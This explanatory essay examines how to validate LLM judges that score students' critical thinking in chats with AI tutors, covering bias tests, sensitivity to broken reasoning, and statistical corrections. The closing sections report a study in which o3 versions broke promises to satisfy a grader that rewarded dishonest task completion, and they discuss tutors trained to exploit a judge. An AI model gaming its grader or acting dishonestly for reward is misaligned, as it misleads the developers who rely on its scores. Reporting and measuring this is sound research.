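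The study doesn't measure bias in the judge. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the student's background, but the judge may not have followed it. Zhao and colleagues argue that the judge's leniency towards questions the tutors answer themselves doesn't affect their comparisons because it applies equally to both groups. That is true only if the tutors answer their own questions equally often for both. If a tutor did so more often for immigrant students, the judge's error would hide part of the difference between the groups.

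Researchers can test whether a student's stated identity influences a judge by giving it the same transcript twice, once with a note that the student is an immigrant and once with a note that she was born in the country. Only the note changes, so a consistent difference in scores over many transcripts must come from the judge. The simplest remedy is to leave out names and background information, though a student may reveal them in the conversation.

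Testing for bias against dialect and second-language writing takes an extra step, because changing the language of a reply can also change its meaning. Bilingual or bidialectal experts would first have to confirm that the two versions contain the same reasoning. The judge could then score both versions, and separate groups of human raters could score one version each. If the judge scored the second-language versions 0.5 points lower on average and the human raters scored them 0.2 points lower, the judge would share a bias of 0.2 points with the humans and add 0.3 points of its own.

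Comparing the judge only with human ratings would miss the shared 0.2. This is a particular risk for models trained on human scores, such as the Llama version Peczuh and colleagues trained on school essays. If the raters penalise non-standard English, the model will learn to do so too, and its agreement with them may improve as a result. More scores from the same raters won't fix this, so the raters need to be checked with paired versions of the same reasoning before a model is trained on their scores.

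## Does the score change when the reasoning changes?

Researchers need to damage the reasoning in a reply and see whether the score falls, as well as check that the score stays the same when it should. A judge that gives every student a 3 would pass the second check. It has none of the biases described so far, because its score doesn't change with padding, the student's first language, or a repeated run, but it doesn't measure critical thinking either.

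### Edits that keep the reasoning and edits that break it

Suppose Lena had answered the chatbot's remark about the new teachers with "Marks went up, but the school also got two new maths teachers, so the later start may not be the reason." The table lists four ways to edit the chat.

| Edit | Edited text | Should her score change? |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the clauses | "The school also got two new maths teachers, so the later start may not be why marks went up." | No |
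| Make the wording informal | "marks went up but they also got 2 new maths teachers so maybe its not the later start" | No |
| Turn a possibility into a certainty | "Marks went up, but the school also got two new maths teachers, so the later start is not the reason." | Yes, it should fall |
| Change only the chatbot's message | The chatbot now says that the teachers arrived a year after marks went up. Lena's message stays the same. | Yes, it should fall |

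The third edit replaces two words, so that Lena claims to have ruled out a cause when she has only found another possible one. The fourth leaves her words alone but makes her point a bad one, because teachers who arrived after the rise can't explain it. Only a conversation allows an edit like this. A judge that rewards her message for having the form of an alternative explanation will give the same score to the chats before and after this edit.

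*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the two requirements as two probabilities. In its notation, x is a text, T is an edit, Tx is the edited text and J(x) is the judge's verdict.

Invariance: S = P[J(Tx) = J(x)], for edits that preserve the construct

Construct sensitivity: R = P[J(Tx) ≠ J(x)], for edits that change the construct

If a judge keeps its score on 92 of 100 harmless rewordings and changes it on 40 of 100 edits that break the reasoning, S is 0.92 and R is 0.40.

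The judge that always gives a 3 has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while a judge that changes its score after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. S and R can vary independently because they are measured on different sets of edits. Developers could therefore remove every known bias and raise S to 1, yet still have a judge whose scores don't depend on the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues always report R and S together, because their average can be misleading. The judge that always gives a 3 averages 0.5, and so does one that passes or fails each text by tossing a coin. It is more useful to subtract the rate of changes on harmless edits, 1 − S, from R. This gives 0 for both judges, although it still doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes.

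R also counts changes in either direction, so a judge that raised Lena's score for sounding more certain would get the same credit as one that lowered it. For grading, it would be better to count only changes in the right direction.

### Overclaiming in scientific sentences

Chen and colleagues measured S and R for a narrow construct, whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. They made sentences overclaim with two kinds of edit. Scope edits make the claim cover more cases, for example by turning "some" into "all". Strength edits make the claim firmer without changing its coverage, by removing a hedge such as "may", dropping the conditions under which researchers observed an effect, or adding a word such as "substantially". The control edits that passed checking changed only the formatting, the formality or the order of clauses.

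One model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked that each edit left the facts alone and changed only what it was supposed to. Three people then read each pair of sentences alongside the evidence, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either claimed too much. An edit counted only if most of the three agreed with its intended effect. The judge models came from different families than the models that wrote and checked the edits.

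Human readers are essential for checking whether an edit has widened the claim. In an earlier version of the study, a model did this check and rejected all 12 strength edits. Each time, it identified the change but judged that it didn't matter. A test built that way would contain only flaws that models can already recognise, so it would overstate every judge's ability.

On average, any two readers agreed on about 85% of the pairs. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to create overclaiming, but only 96 of the 190 control edits were usable. Two types of control edit, both of which made sentences longer, failed because the readers disagreed too much about them. This was partly because the model writing the edits had padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim. After a filter removed such phrases, one reader still thought describing something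 more precisely changed the claim. Anyone who pads students' messages to test for length bias could run into the same problem.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on material from four domains, which they don't name. They had each judge grade the sentences on a scale and chose the cut-offs that turned grades into verdicts. A cut-off that makes a judge change its verdict more easily usually raises R and lowers S, so they compared the judges at settings where S was at least 0.90.

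| Judge | S | R, all edits | R, scope edits | R, strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
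| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges changed their verdict on 5.5% of the harmless edits and on 32% of the edits that should have changed it. They responded to overclaiming but missed about two cases in three. Llama 4 Scout behaves much like a judge that always gives the same score. It ties for the highest invariance, so a developer who tested only for bias would have considered it one of the two best judges.

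Some of the missed cases may be due to the cut-offs, because a judge can grade an edited sentence slightly lower without changing its verdict. Similarly, on a four-level rubric, one overconfident word might reasonably leave Lena at a 3. Researchers who test a judge of critical thinking should therefore include some edits serious enough to lower the score by a whole level, or ask the judge for finer scores.

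Chen and colleagues argue that weak judges don't explain the low sensitivity, but all seven judges they tested are small or low-cost models. The best of them missed 44% of the edits, and stronger models may well do better. Such results also go out of date quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most no longer held or had become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Chen and colleagues have released their edits and human labels, so anyone can run the same test on a current model.

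### Claims that cover more and claims that sound surer

All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits than to strength edits, with an average gap of 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). Edit length doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the two kinds of edit changed sentences by similar amounts. Scope edits also tended to lengthen sentences, and the judges graded longer sentences slightly higher, which should have made scope edits harder to detect.

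The evidence for the gap between scope and strength edits is still weaker than the evidence for low overall sensitivity. Chen and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.33 and said in advance that they would reject the idea if the gap was below 0.10. For Llama 4 Scout, it was 0.003. The categories also overlap. The judges changed their verdict on 38% of the strength edits that removed conditions, but on only 30% of the scope edits that widened the population. A grouping that Chen and colleagues tried afterwards fits the results slightly better than their planned one.

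The result for hedges matters most for critical thinking. When an edit removed a hedge that the evidence required, the judges changed their verdict only 21% of the time, the lowest rate for any type of edit. In a short message, whether someone's confidence fits the evidence may depend entirely on a word like "probably". A judge that rarely changes its verdict when that word is removed can't assess this part of critical thinking, even if it assesses the rest well.

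Chen and colleagues also state in their abstract that pressure to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of overclaiming, but they hadn't run that experiment. They also hadn't tested whether combining several judges, or several runs of one judge, improves sensitivity. There is no strong reason to expect an improvement if the judges all overlook the same words. Vantage's 20 ratings per message, for example, make its scores steadier but could all contain the same oversight.

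These figures are for overclaiming in scientific sentences, and R for critical thinking in dialogue could be higher or lower. Many reasoning errors are more obvious than a missing "may" and should be easier to catch. But a flaw in a conversation may depend on something the chatbot said ten messages earlier, as in the edit that changed when the teachers arrived. To find out, researchers could edit a few hundred real transcripts, have teachers confirm which edits damage the reasoning, and calculate S and R separately for each kind of damage. That would be strong evidence for the step from a score to a skill in Kane's chain and cost far less than following students for months.

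### Labels that a word counter can predict

Chen and colleagues argue that judges' agreement with human labels often doesn't reveal how much the judges miss, because features unrelated to the construct can partly predict those labels.

They built three simple programs. One uses only the length of a text, another counts things like punctuation, digits and hedging words, and the third uses short strings of characters. None is given the question or the evidence. They trained the programs on labels from five public datasets used to develop or test judges and tested them on examples held back from training. In four of the datasets, the label records which of two answers is better, so random guessing would be right half the time.

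| Dataset | Labels matched by the best simple program |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time instead of in pairs. The programs did only slightly better than chance on it (a kappa of 0.068), so the range of 55% to 67% covers only the other four datasets.

RewardBench shows how hard it is to keep answer length from predicting which answer is better. Its designers tried to stop judges from succeeding by preferring long answers. As a result, the better answer is the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs, so a program that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench came closest to chance because it includes each pair in several styles, which makes style a poor guide to the right answer.

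High agreement is some evidence of valid evaluation on these four datasets, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it is not. The simple programs matched 67.4% of the labels on MT-Bench, so a judge that matches 85% must be using something the programs did not. Length is also sometimes a legitimate clue, and the programs may pick up some real content, since strings of up to five characters include whole words such as "not" and "may".

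The argument is much stronger for datasets whose labels follow from how someone produced the texts. Chen and colleagues tested one such dataset, made by an overlapping team, in which each pair contains a well-supported answer and a deliberately flawed one. The simple programs picked the right answer 99.6% of the time, so a judge could score almost perfectly on this dataset without considering the evidence. The same could easily happen in education if researchers asked a model to play strong and weak students and then tested whether a judge could tell them apart, because the simulated strong students might just write more.

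The remedy is to report how often a simple program agrees with the teachers alongside how often the judge does. Suppose two teachers pick the same chat as better reasoned 80% of the time, and a word counter picks the teachers' choice 75% of the time. A judge that matches the teachers 77% of the time has then shown very little. If the word counter matched them only 52% of the time, the same 77% would be impressive. Any study that already has the teachers' scores and the transcripts could add this comparison within a day.

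### Fallacies and weak arguments

Fallacies are a useful test of a judge because they can be fluent and persuasive even when their reasoning fails. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutor that discusses fallacies from American presidential debates. In one example, a student believes that a candidate is unfit for office because of a friend's scandals. The facts may be true, but the argument relies on a weak, unstated assumption that a friend's conduct reflects the candidate's ability. A judge has to identify that assumption before it can object to it.

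Shi and colleagues used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, to grade the tutoring. It read whole dialogues and decided whether the tutor had avoided each of eight faults, such as failing to challenge an illogical argument, never asking for evidence, or giving in to the student. To check its grading, three people labelled 100 simulated dialogues and settled their disagreements. For each fault, the researchers then drew 30 dialogues, half labelled as showing the fault and half as avoiding it. QwQ-32B's F1 scores averaged just over 0.73.

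That is less impressive than it sounds. With 15 dialogues of each kind, a judge that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.67 for the "yes" label, because it finds all 15 true cases and half of its "yes" answers are right. If the reported scores are for one label, as is common, QwQ-32B did only a little better. Shi and colleagues then rechecked the human labels, because the dialogues were long and people had found them difficult, and concluded that QwQ-32B had been right at least 80% of the time on every fault. The recheck may well have corrected real mistakes, but the 80% figure would be too high if the researchers could see QwQ-32B's answers while rechecking or looked mainly at the disagreements.

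More importantly, QwQ-32B graded the tutor's moves rather than the student's reasoning. A judge can often tell from the transcript whether a tutor asked for evidence without knowing whether the student's argument is sound. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can follow an argument over ten rounds, but weak evidence that it can tell a good argument from a fallacy. More direct evidence comes from the school essays, where the Llama model that Peczuh and colleagues trained agreed poorly with the human scores for avoiding fallacies.

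In a pilot for the tutoring study, GPT-4o played the tutor while a student defended a fallacy, and 53% of the dialogues contained no explicit challenge to the student. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models changed their position when persuaded with fallacies. A model acting as a tutor may avoid challenging a student out of politeness, and it might be more critical when told to grade. Still, a judge needs to resist bad arguments even when a student defends them confidently and at length.

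Instructions can greatly change how critical a judge is. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify weak research proposals, and part of it uses experts' judgements of soundness as the standard. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals and accepted all the sound ones. With a prompt that told it to be more aggressive, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also rejected about 26% of the sound ones.

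With the ordinary prompt, Llama approved almost every proposal. With the aggressive prompt, it rejected unsound proposals about twice as often as sound ones, so it had not just become uniformly harsher. Some of its apparent insensitivity therefore came from a tendency not to criticise. A school could similarly tell a model to look for the most serious flaw before scoring, but it would have to check how many good arguments the model then marks down.

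### Choosing between research proposals

The judges in those tests were mostly small or old. Stronger models can have trouble too when no simple feature separates good work from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so differences in fluency were probably small. The task tests research judgement rather than critical thinking in general, but it also requires assessing whether a plan would support the conclusions its author hopes to draw.

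Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident in their preference and the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and most models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

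With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may be barely better than chance or only moderately worse than the researchers. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers said that Fable 5 did better when it could reason for longer, while other models did not.

Accuracy also depended on whether the two proposals answered the same research question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A model grading critical thinking could make a similar mistake by rewarding the student who keeps closest to the teacher's question over one who notices that the question rests on a false assumption.

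The human figure of 77% is a demanding comparison because the researchers reached it after discussing the proposals, which the models could not do. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. When a reader raised this on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers behind *TASTE* accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader pointed out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The labels may therefore differ quite a bit from the field's considered view.

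Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. In their test, though, a model's performance on other tasks was a poor guide to how well it judged. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents. A school therefore shouldn't choose a judge by its general ability, because a model that would get top marks on Lena's assignment could still miss what is wrong with her answer.

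## Using the scores to compare tutors, students or teaching methods

How accurate a judge has to be depends on how a school uses its scores. If Lena gets a comment such as "You didn't ask who ran the study", she can reread the chat and ignore the comment if it is wrong. Feedback mainly needs to be true and useful most of the time, and a judge that is half a level too harsh does little harm. A grade needs stronger evidence because Lena can't easily check whether a 3 is right. The score has to be accurate for each student, especially near a pass mark, and equally accurate for students from different groups.

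When a school compares two tutoring systems, the judge's random errors on individual students matter much less than when it grades those students individually, but its systematic errors must be the same for both tutors. Training a tutoring model on the scores is the most demanding use, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior the judge overrates. The judge therefore has to stay accurate on conversations that training has shaped to score highly.

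### A difference that does not exist

Suppose a school tries two AI tutors, and students think critically in exactly half of their messages with each. A judge labels every message as showing critical thinking or not, and with both tutors it detects 90% of the messages that show it. But one tutor is wordier, its students start to copy its long, careful sentences, and the judge mistakes some of these for reasoning. It wrongly labels 30% of these students' messages without critical thinking as showing it, compared with 10% for the other tutor's students.

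| Per 100 student messages | Wordier tutor | Other tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with critical thinking | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, credited by the judge | 45 | 45 |
| Messages without critical thinking | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, wrongly credited by the judge | 15 | 5 |
| Total credited by the judge | 60 | 50 |

The judge's scores are 60% and 50%, and the whole difference comes from differential error, meaning judge error that differs between the groups compared. Collecting more conversations wouldn't remove the difference, which would still be about 10 points, and highly statistically significant, with 10,000 messages per tutor.

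An overall agreement figure wouldn't show the problem either. If perfect human raters labelled an equal mix of messages from both tutors, the judge would match them 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, which many developers would be happy with.

The false difference grows when critical thinking is rare, because there are more messages without it that the judge can wrongly credit. If students thought critically in only 10% of their messages with each tutor, the judge would report 36% for the wordier tutor and 18% for the other, so the wordier tutor would look twice as good.

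Errors that are equally common for both tutors can't create a difference between them, but they do shrink a real one. If, for both tutors, the judge detected 90% of real cases and wrongly credited 10% of the other messages, a true difference of 10 percentage points would be measured as 8.

### Correcting the reported rates

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that also works for LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a convenient form:

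true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the wordier tutor, this is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, and for the other tutor it is (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.50, so the false difference between them disappears.

Researchers need human labels for some of the messages to estimate the error rates. Estimating one set of rates for both tutors saves money but can make the comparison less accurate. In this example, the shared false-positive rate would be 20%, and the corrected figures would be 57% and 43%. The correction would increase the false difference between the tutors from 10 points to 14, because the formula divides by the gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate (here 0.7), which magnifies any remaining error.

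*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula still works when good answers are more common in the human-labelled sample than in the full set. A school could therefore reuse the judge's measured error rates for a weaker class if the judge makes the same kinds of errors there, but it shouldn't assume that the errors stay the same with a new tutor.

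Using the same error rates for both sides of a comparison can even reverse the result, as Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Mistral Large judged two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on their answers to biology questions. An answer key showed that Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate.

| Method tested by Fiedler | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
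|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction made the error much worse. Using separate error rates avoided a confident wrong result, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's detection rate exceeded its false-positive rate by only 9 points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends publishing this gap for each system and making weaker claims when it is small or differs between systems.

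The formula can also give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula can't recover those defects from a reported rate of zero. It would fail in the same way with a judge that never recognises students correcting themselves.

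### How many human ratings a comparison needs

Prediction-powered inference, the last method in Fiedler's comparison, corrects the average score directly. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

average judge score on unrated messages + average of (human score − judge score) on rated messages

Suppose the judge finds critical thinking in 60% of 10,000 messages that nobody has rated. Teachers rate another 100 messages, drawn at random, and find it in 46 of them, while the judge finds it in 57. The judge's figure for the sample is 11 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 messages is 60% − 11% = 49%. The teachers' ratings alone would have given 46%. The judge's lower figure for the sample, 57% rather than 60%, suggests that the sample happened to contain less critical thinking than usual.

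In a refined version, researchers multiply the judge's scores by a weight chosen to minimise the estimate's uncertainty. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. If the judge is useless, the best weight is near zero and the estimate relies on the human ratings. But the method estimates how the human raters would have scored all the messages, so it keeps any bias they have. The rated messages must also be a random sample for each tutor.

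The human ratings largely determine the uncertainty. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when there are many more unrated messages than rated ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

V × (1 − R²) / n

V is the variance of the human scores, R² is the squared correlation between the judge and the humans, and n is the number of messages the humans rate. An R² of 0.5 halves the number of human ratings needed. Scoring more messages with the judge hardly helps once most of the error comes from having few human ratings.

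In the example of the two tutors, R² is 0.375 for the wordier tutor and 0.64 for the other. Even with the judge, teachers would need to rate about 190 messages per tutor for a school to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points. That is roughly half the 390 or so needed without the judge.

With only 100 rated messages per tutor, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points with prediction-powered inference, 14 with the human ratings alone and 15 with Rogan–Gladen. The school would therefore do slightly better using the human ratings alone than using Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen uses those ratings only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out how often the humans found critical thinking. It can therefore use a sample with a different mix of messages, but it wastes information when the sample is random.

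These calculations treat every message as independent, although ten messages from one student provide less evidence than ten messages from ten students. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in reviews of scientific papers by resampling whole papers to calculate its intervals. A tutoring study could resample whole students, or whole classes if each class used one tutor. For the same reason, teachers should rate a few messages from many students instead of many messages from a few.

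Raters also shouldn't know which tutor a student used or what the judge decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on its labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards the verdict. This bias would make a judge's errors look rarer than they are.

A school can reject some bad LLM judges without any human ratings. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of checks that look for missing or constant scores, compare each candidate with two commercial models, test whether judges favour their own model family, and test whether the conclusion depends on the judge. In a test on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, the checks showed that one of the two coaching models gave cut-off answers, which partly explained its lower scores.

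Screening can't replace human ratings, though. If two judges both count the wordier tutor's style as reasoning, the scores will be 60% and 50% from each, and their agreement will make the false difference look more credible. A candidate also passes the similarity check if the data show no clear difference from the commercial models, so a small sample makes passing easier. DeShong and colleagues have proposed a final comparison with experts but have not carried it out.

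### When the teaching method changes the errors

Errors tied to a teaching method can distort a trial even when a judge is accurate overall. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows this with a simulation in which the true effect of a treatment was 1.0. A labeller that made random mistakes and was right 85% of the time gave an estimate of 0.62. Two others were right about 94% of the time, but one mostly missed cases in the treatment group and the other mostly missed cases in the control group. Their estimates of 0.37 and 1.43 were both further from the true effect than the less accurate labeller's.

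*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a model that scores one group slightly too high and the other too low by the same amount. The model's average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by the sizes of the two errors added together.

Yang and Wang then had eight models rescore essays from a real trial of a literacy programme, with 5,494 first- and second-grade students in 30 American schools. Trained human raters had scored the claims, evidence and conclusions in the children's arguments. The effect of the programme was 0.44 with the human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. All eight models' scores showed a benefit, but a school deciding whether it was worth the cost could have reached different decisions depending on the model.

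GPT-OSS 120B had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73) but gave a fairly modest effect, while Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.65 and gave an effect of 0.35, closer to the human raters' 0.44. Some of the shrinkage is probably due to random error, which spreads the scores out and so makes a given difference smaller relative to that spread. If the effects are in standard deviations, random error alone would reduce 0.44 to about 0.32 for GPT-OSS and 0.29 for Gemma. Gemma's actual effect was larger than that, so the errors may also have differed between the two groups of children.

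In a more extreme case, Carson Rodrigues reported in a June 2026 preprint that AI agents working in teams made more false statements when they could read all of one another's messages, and concluded that errors were spreading through the team. Rodrigues has since withdrawn that conclusion in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026). The agents were planning a trip, and one of them had instructions that named the wrong city. The judge counting false statements had instructions to flag any statement that contradicted the facts. It therefore flagged teammates who pointed out the mistake, because they had to mention the wrong city to do so.

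The outputs behind the June preprint no longer exist, so Rodrigues rescored a later version of the experiment. In that version, sharing all messages had raised the original judge's error score by 26.5 percentage points. Three new judges separated agents' own claims from claims the agents attributed to others. For agents' own claims, the difference was −2.1 points, which is compatible with no effect. Of the 50 messages from teammates who could see the wrong city, 49 attributed it to another agent or source, and none asserted it.

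No human has checked these labels yet, and only ten trials had full message sharing. In further trials, the change was −5.1 points when two judges had to agree that an agent had made a false claim, and +1.6 points when one judge was enough. Sharing messages may therefore have had a small effect in either direction, but the original increase of 26.5 points was almost entirely an artefact of the judge's instructions.

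A study of critical thinking could easily have the same flaw. Suppose one class learns to quote a chatbot's claims before challenging them. Lena writes, "You said later starts always raise grades, but that school also got new teachers." A judge that treats the quoted claim as hers will mark her down for overclaiming. As the teaching works better, students will write more messages like this, and the class's scores will fall.

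Researchers can check whether the judge favours one group by comparing its errors across the groups in the study. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how pairs of people work with AI, did this after finding that its LLM judge's scores on one task correlated at 0.65 with word count. The human ratings were consistent with the judge being equally biased in both conditions. However, the human raters agreed only modestly with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.21), and such noisy ratings could hide a moderate difference in bias. With enough human ratings in each group, researchers can also correct the estimated effect, as *More power to you* (2023) proposed for randomised trials whose outcomes are texts.

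### When the criterion decides the result

The judge and the human raters can agree closely on a definition of success that is wrong for the comparison. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) had five small language models tutor students in maths. GPT-5-mini played the students, each of whom had a particular misconception and tried a new problem after the tutoring. The researchers scored the same 2,250 dialogues in three ways. A program that looked for the exact answer reported success in 42.1% of them, and a program that extracted numbers and allowed small differences reported 45.8%. GPT-5-mini, judging whether the student had understood, reported 81.3%.

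Three people also rated 200 of the dialogues, and four LLM judges agreed well with their majority verdict (kappas of 0.74 to 0.91). The people were told, much as the LLM judges were, to assess conceptual understanding rather than whether the number was right. Their agreement therefore shows that the models applied this definition of success as people do, but not that 81.3% is the right figure for a school that wants students to get the next problem right.

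The choice of criterion could also change what a researcher concludes about teaching. In the judge's scores, tutoring worked best for conceptual misconceptions (89.9%) and worst for factual ones (73.2%), but the exact-match program's scores showed almost no such pattern. A study of critical thinking could likewise count any challenge to a claim, only justified challenges, or only conclusions that fit the evidence. Researchers need to choose a definition before they see which tutor scores best under each one.

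*MisconceptDialogue* also reports a separate test in which six models scored five tutors, with an intraclass correlation of 0.007. The correlation was this low partly because the tutors had almost identical success rates, so there was little real difference to measure, while the judges' average scores ranged from 21% to 50%. It would have been close to zero even if the judges had ranked individual dialogues in the same order, so it does not show that the model families disagreed completely.

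The average scores also varied widely because the models had judged the dialogues with mismatched context, a problem that Lee, Woo and colleagues identified. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the success rates were 26% and 33% in that test, but 78.5% when it rescored the 2,250 main dialogues with the right context, close to GPT-5-mini's 81.3%. The two tests used different dialogues, but a difference this large suggests that the information given to a judge can matter far more than which company made the model.

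### Predicting what students do later

A stronger test than agreement with human raters would be whether the scores predict something the judge never saw, such as results on a separate critical thinking test, learning weeks later, or reasoning about a new subject without a tutor. The main human checks of MASA and Vantage compare scores with experts' ratings of the same conversations, so we don't yet know whether a high score from either system predicts better reasoning later. *MisconceptDialogue* can't show this because its students were simulated.

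Its dialogues do show why success in a conversation is a poor measure of learning. In one scenario about running times, simulated students reached the correct answer of 290 minutes with their tutors' help but then failed a new problem that required the same procedure. None of the five tutors prevented this, whichever teaching strategy they used.

To test whether the scores predict later performance, researchers could have the model score students' chats in September, then have teachers who haven't seen the scores mark an unfamiliar task in December. They should then check whether the model's scores predict the December marks better than previous grades and message length do. If they don't, the model may only be measuring fluency or general attainment.

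A judge whose scores predict which students will do well may still rank tutors wrongly. Suppose one tutor prompts students to look for other explanations in every reply, which raises their scores. Within each class, students with higher scores may also do better in December, because strong students tend to do well on both. But if students stop looking for other explanations when nobody prompts them, the tutor has raised their scores without teaching them anything that lasts. To find out which tutor teaches better, the school would have to assign students to tutors at random and compare their December results.

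### Training towards the judge

The judge's scores become less trustworthy once people or models adapt to the judge. Some adaptation is welcome, since a student who starts checking for other causes because it raises her score may be learning to reason. But if she asks about other causes automatically for every claim, her scores will rise faster than her critical thinking improves.

A tutoring model can adapt much further, because developers can train it on the judge's scores over many thousands of conversations. The model needs no other information about the judge. If longer explanations lead students to write in a style that the judge overrates, training will make longer explanations more common.

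Some models also act on their beliefs about what a grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, even dishonestly, and a second copy on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise. For a late version, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

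The later version was therefore much more sensitive to what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, on average, across 14 coding tests. These results come from one model's training and don't involve tutors or students, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly a tutoring model would start to exploit a judge of critical thinking. But they show that good scores can be a poor guide to what a model will do when the grader prefers something other than what the developer intends.

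Training can also make a statistical correction out of date. Suppose a school measures the judge's false-positive rate at 10% before training, and training then makes the tutor wordier and raises the rate to 30%. The reported share of critical thinking rises from 50% to 60%. Using the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 62.5%, although students think critically as often as before. Teachers therefore need to rate a new random sample after each round of training. Developers can also keep a second judge out of the training, but it may overrate long sentences too, so the tutor's students still need an independent test that neither judge scores.
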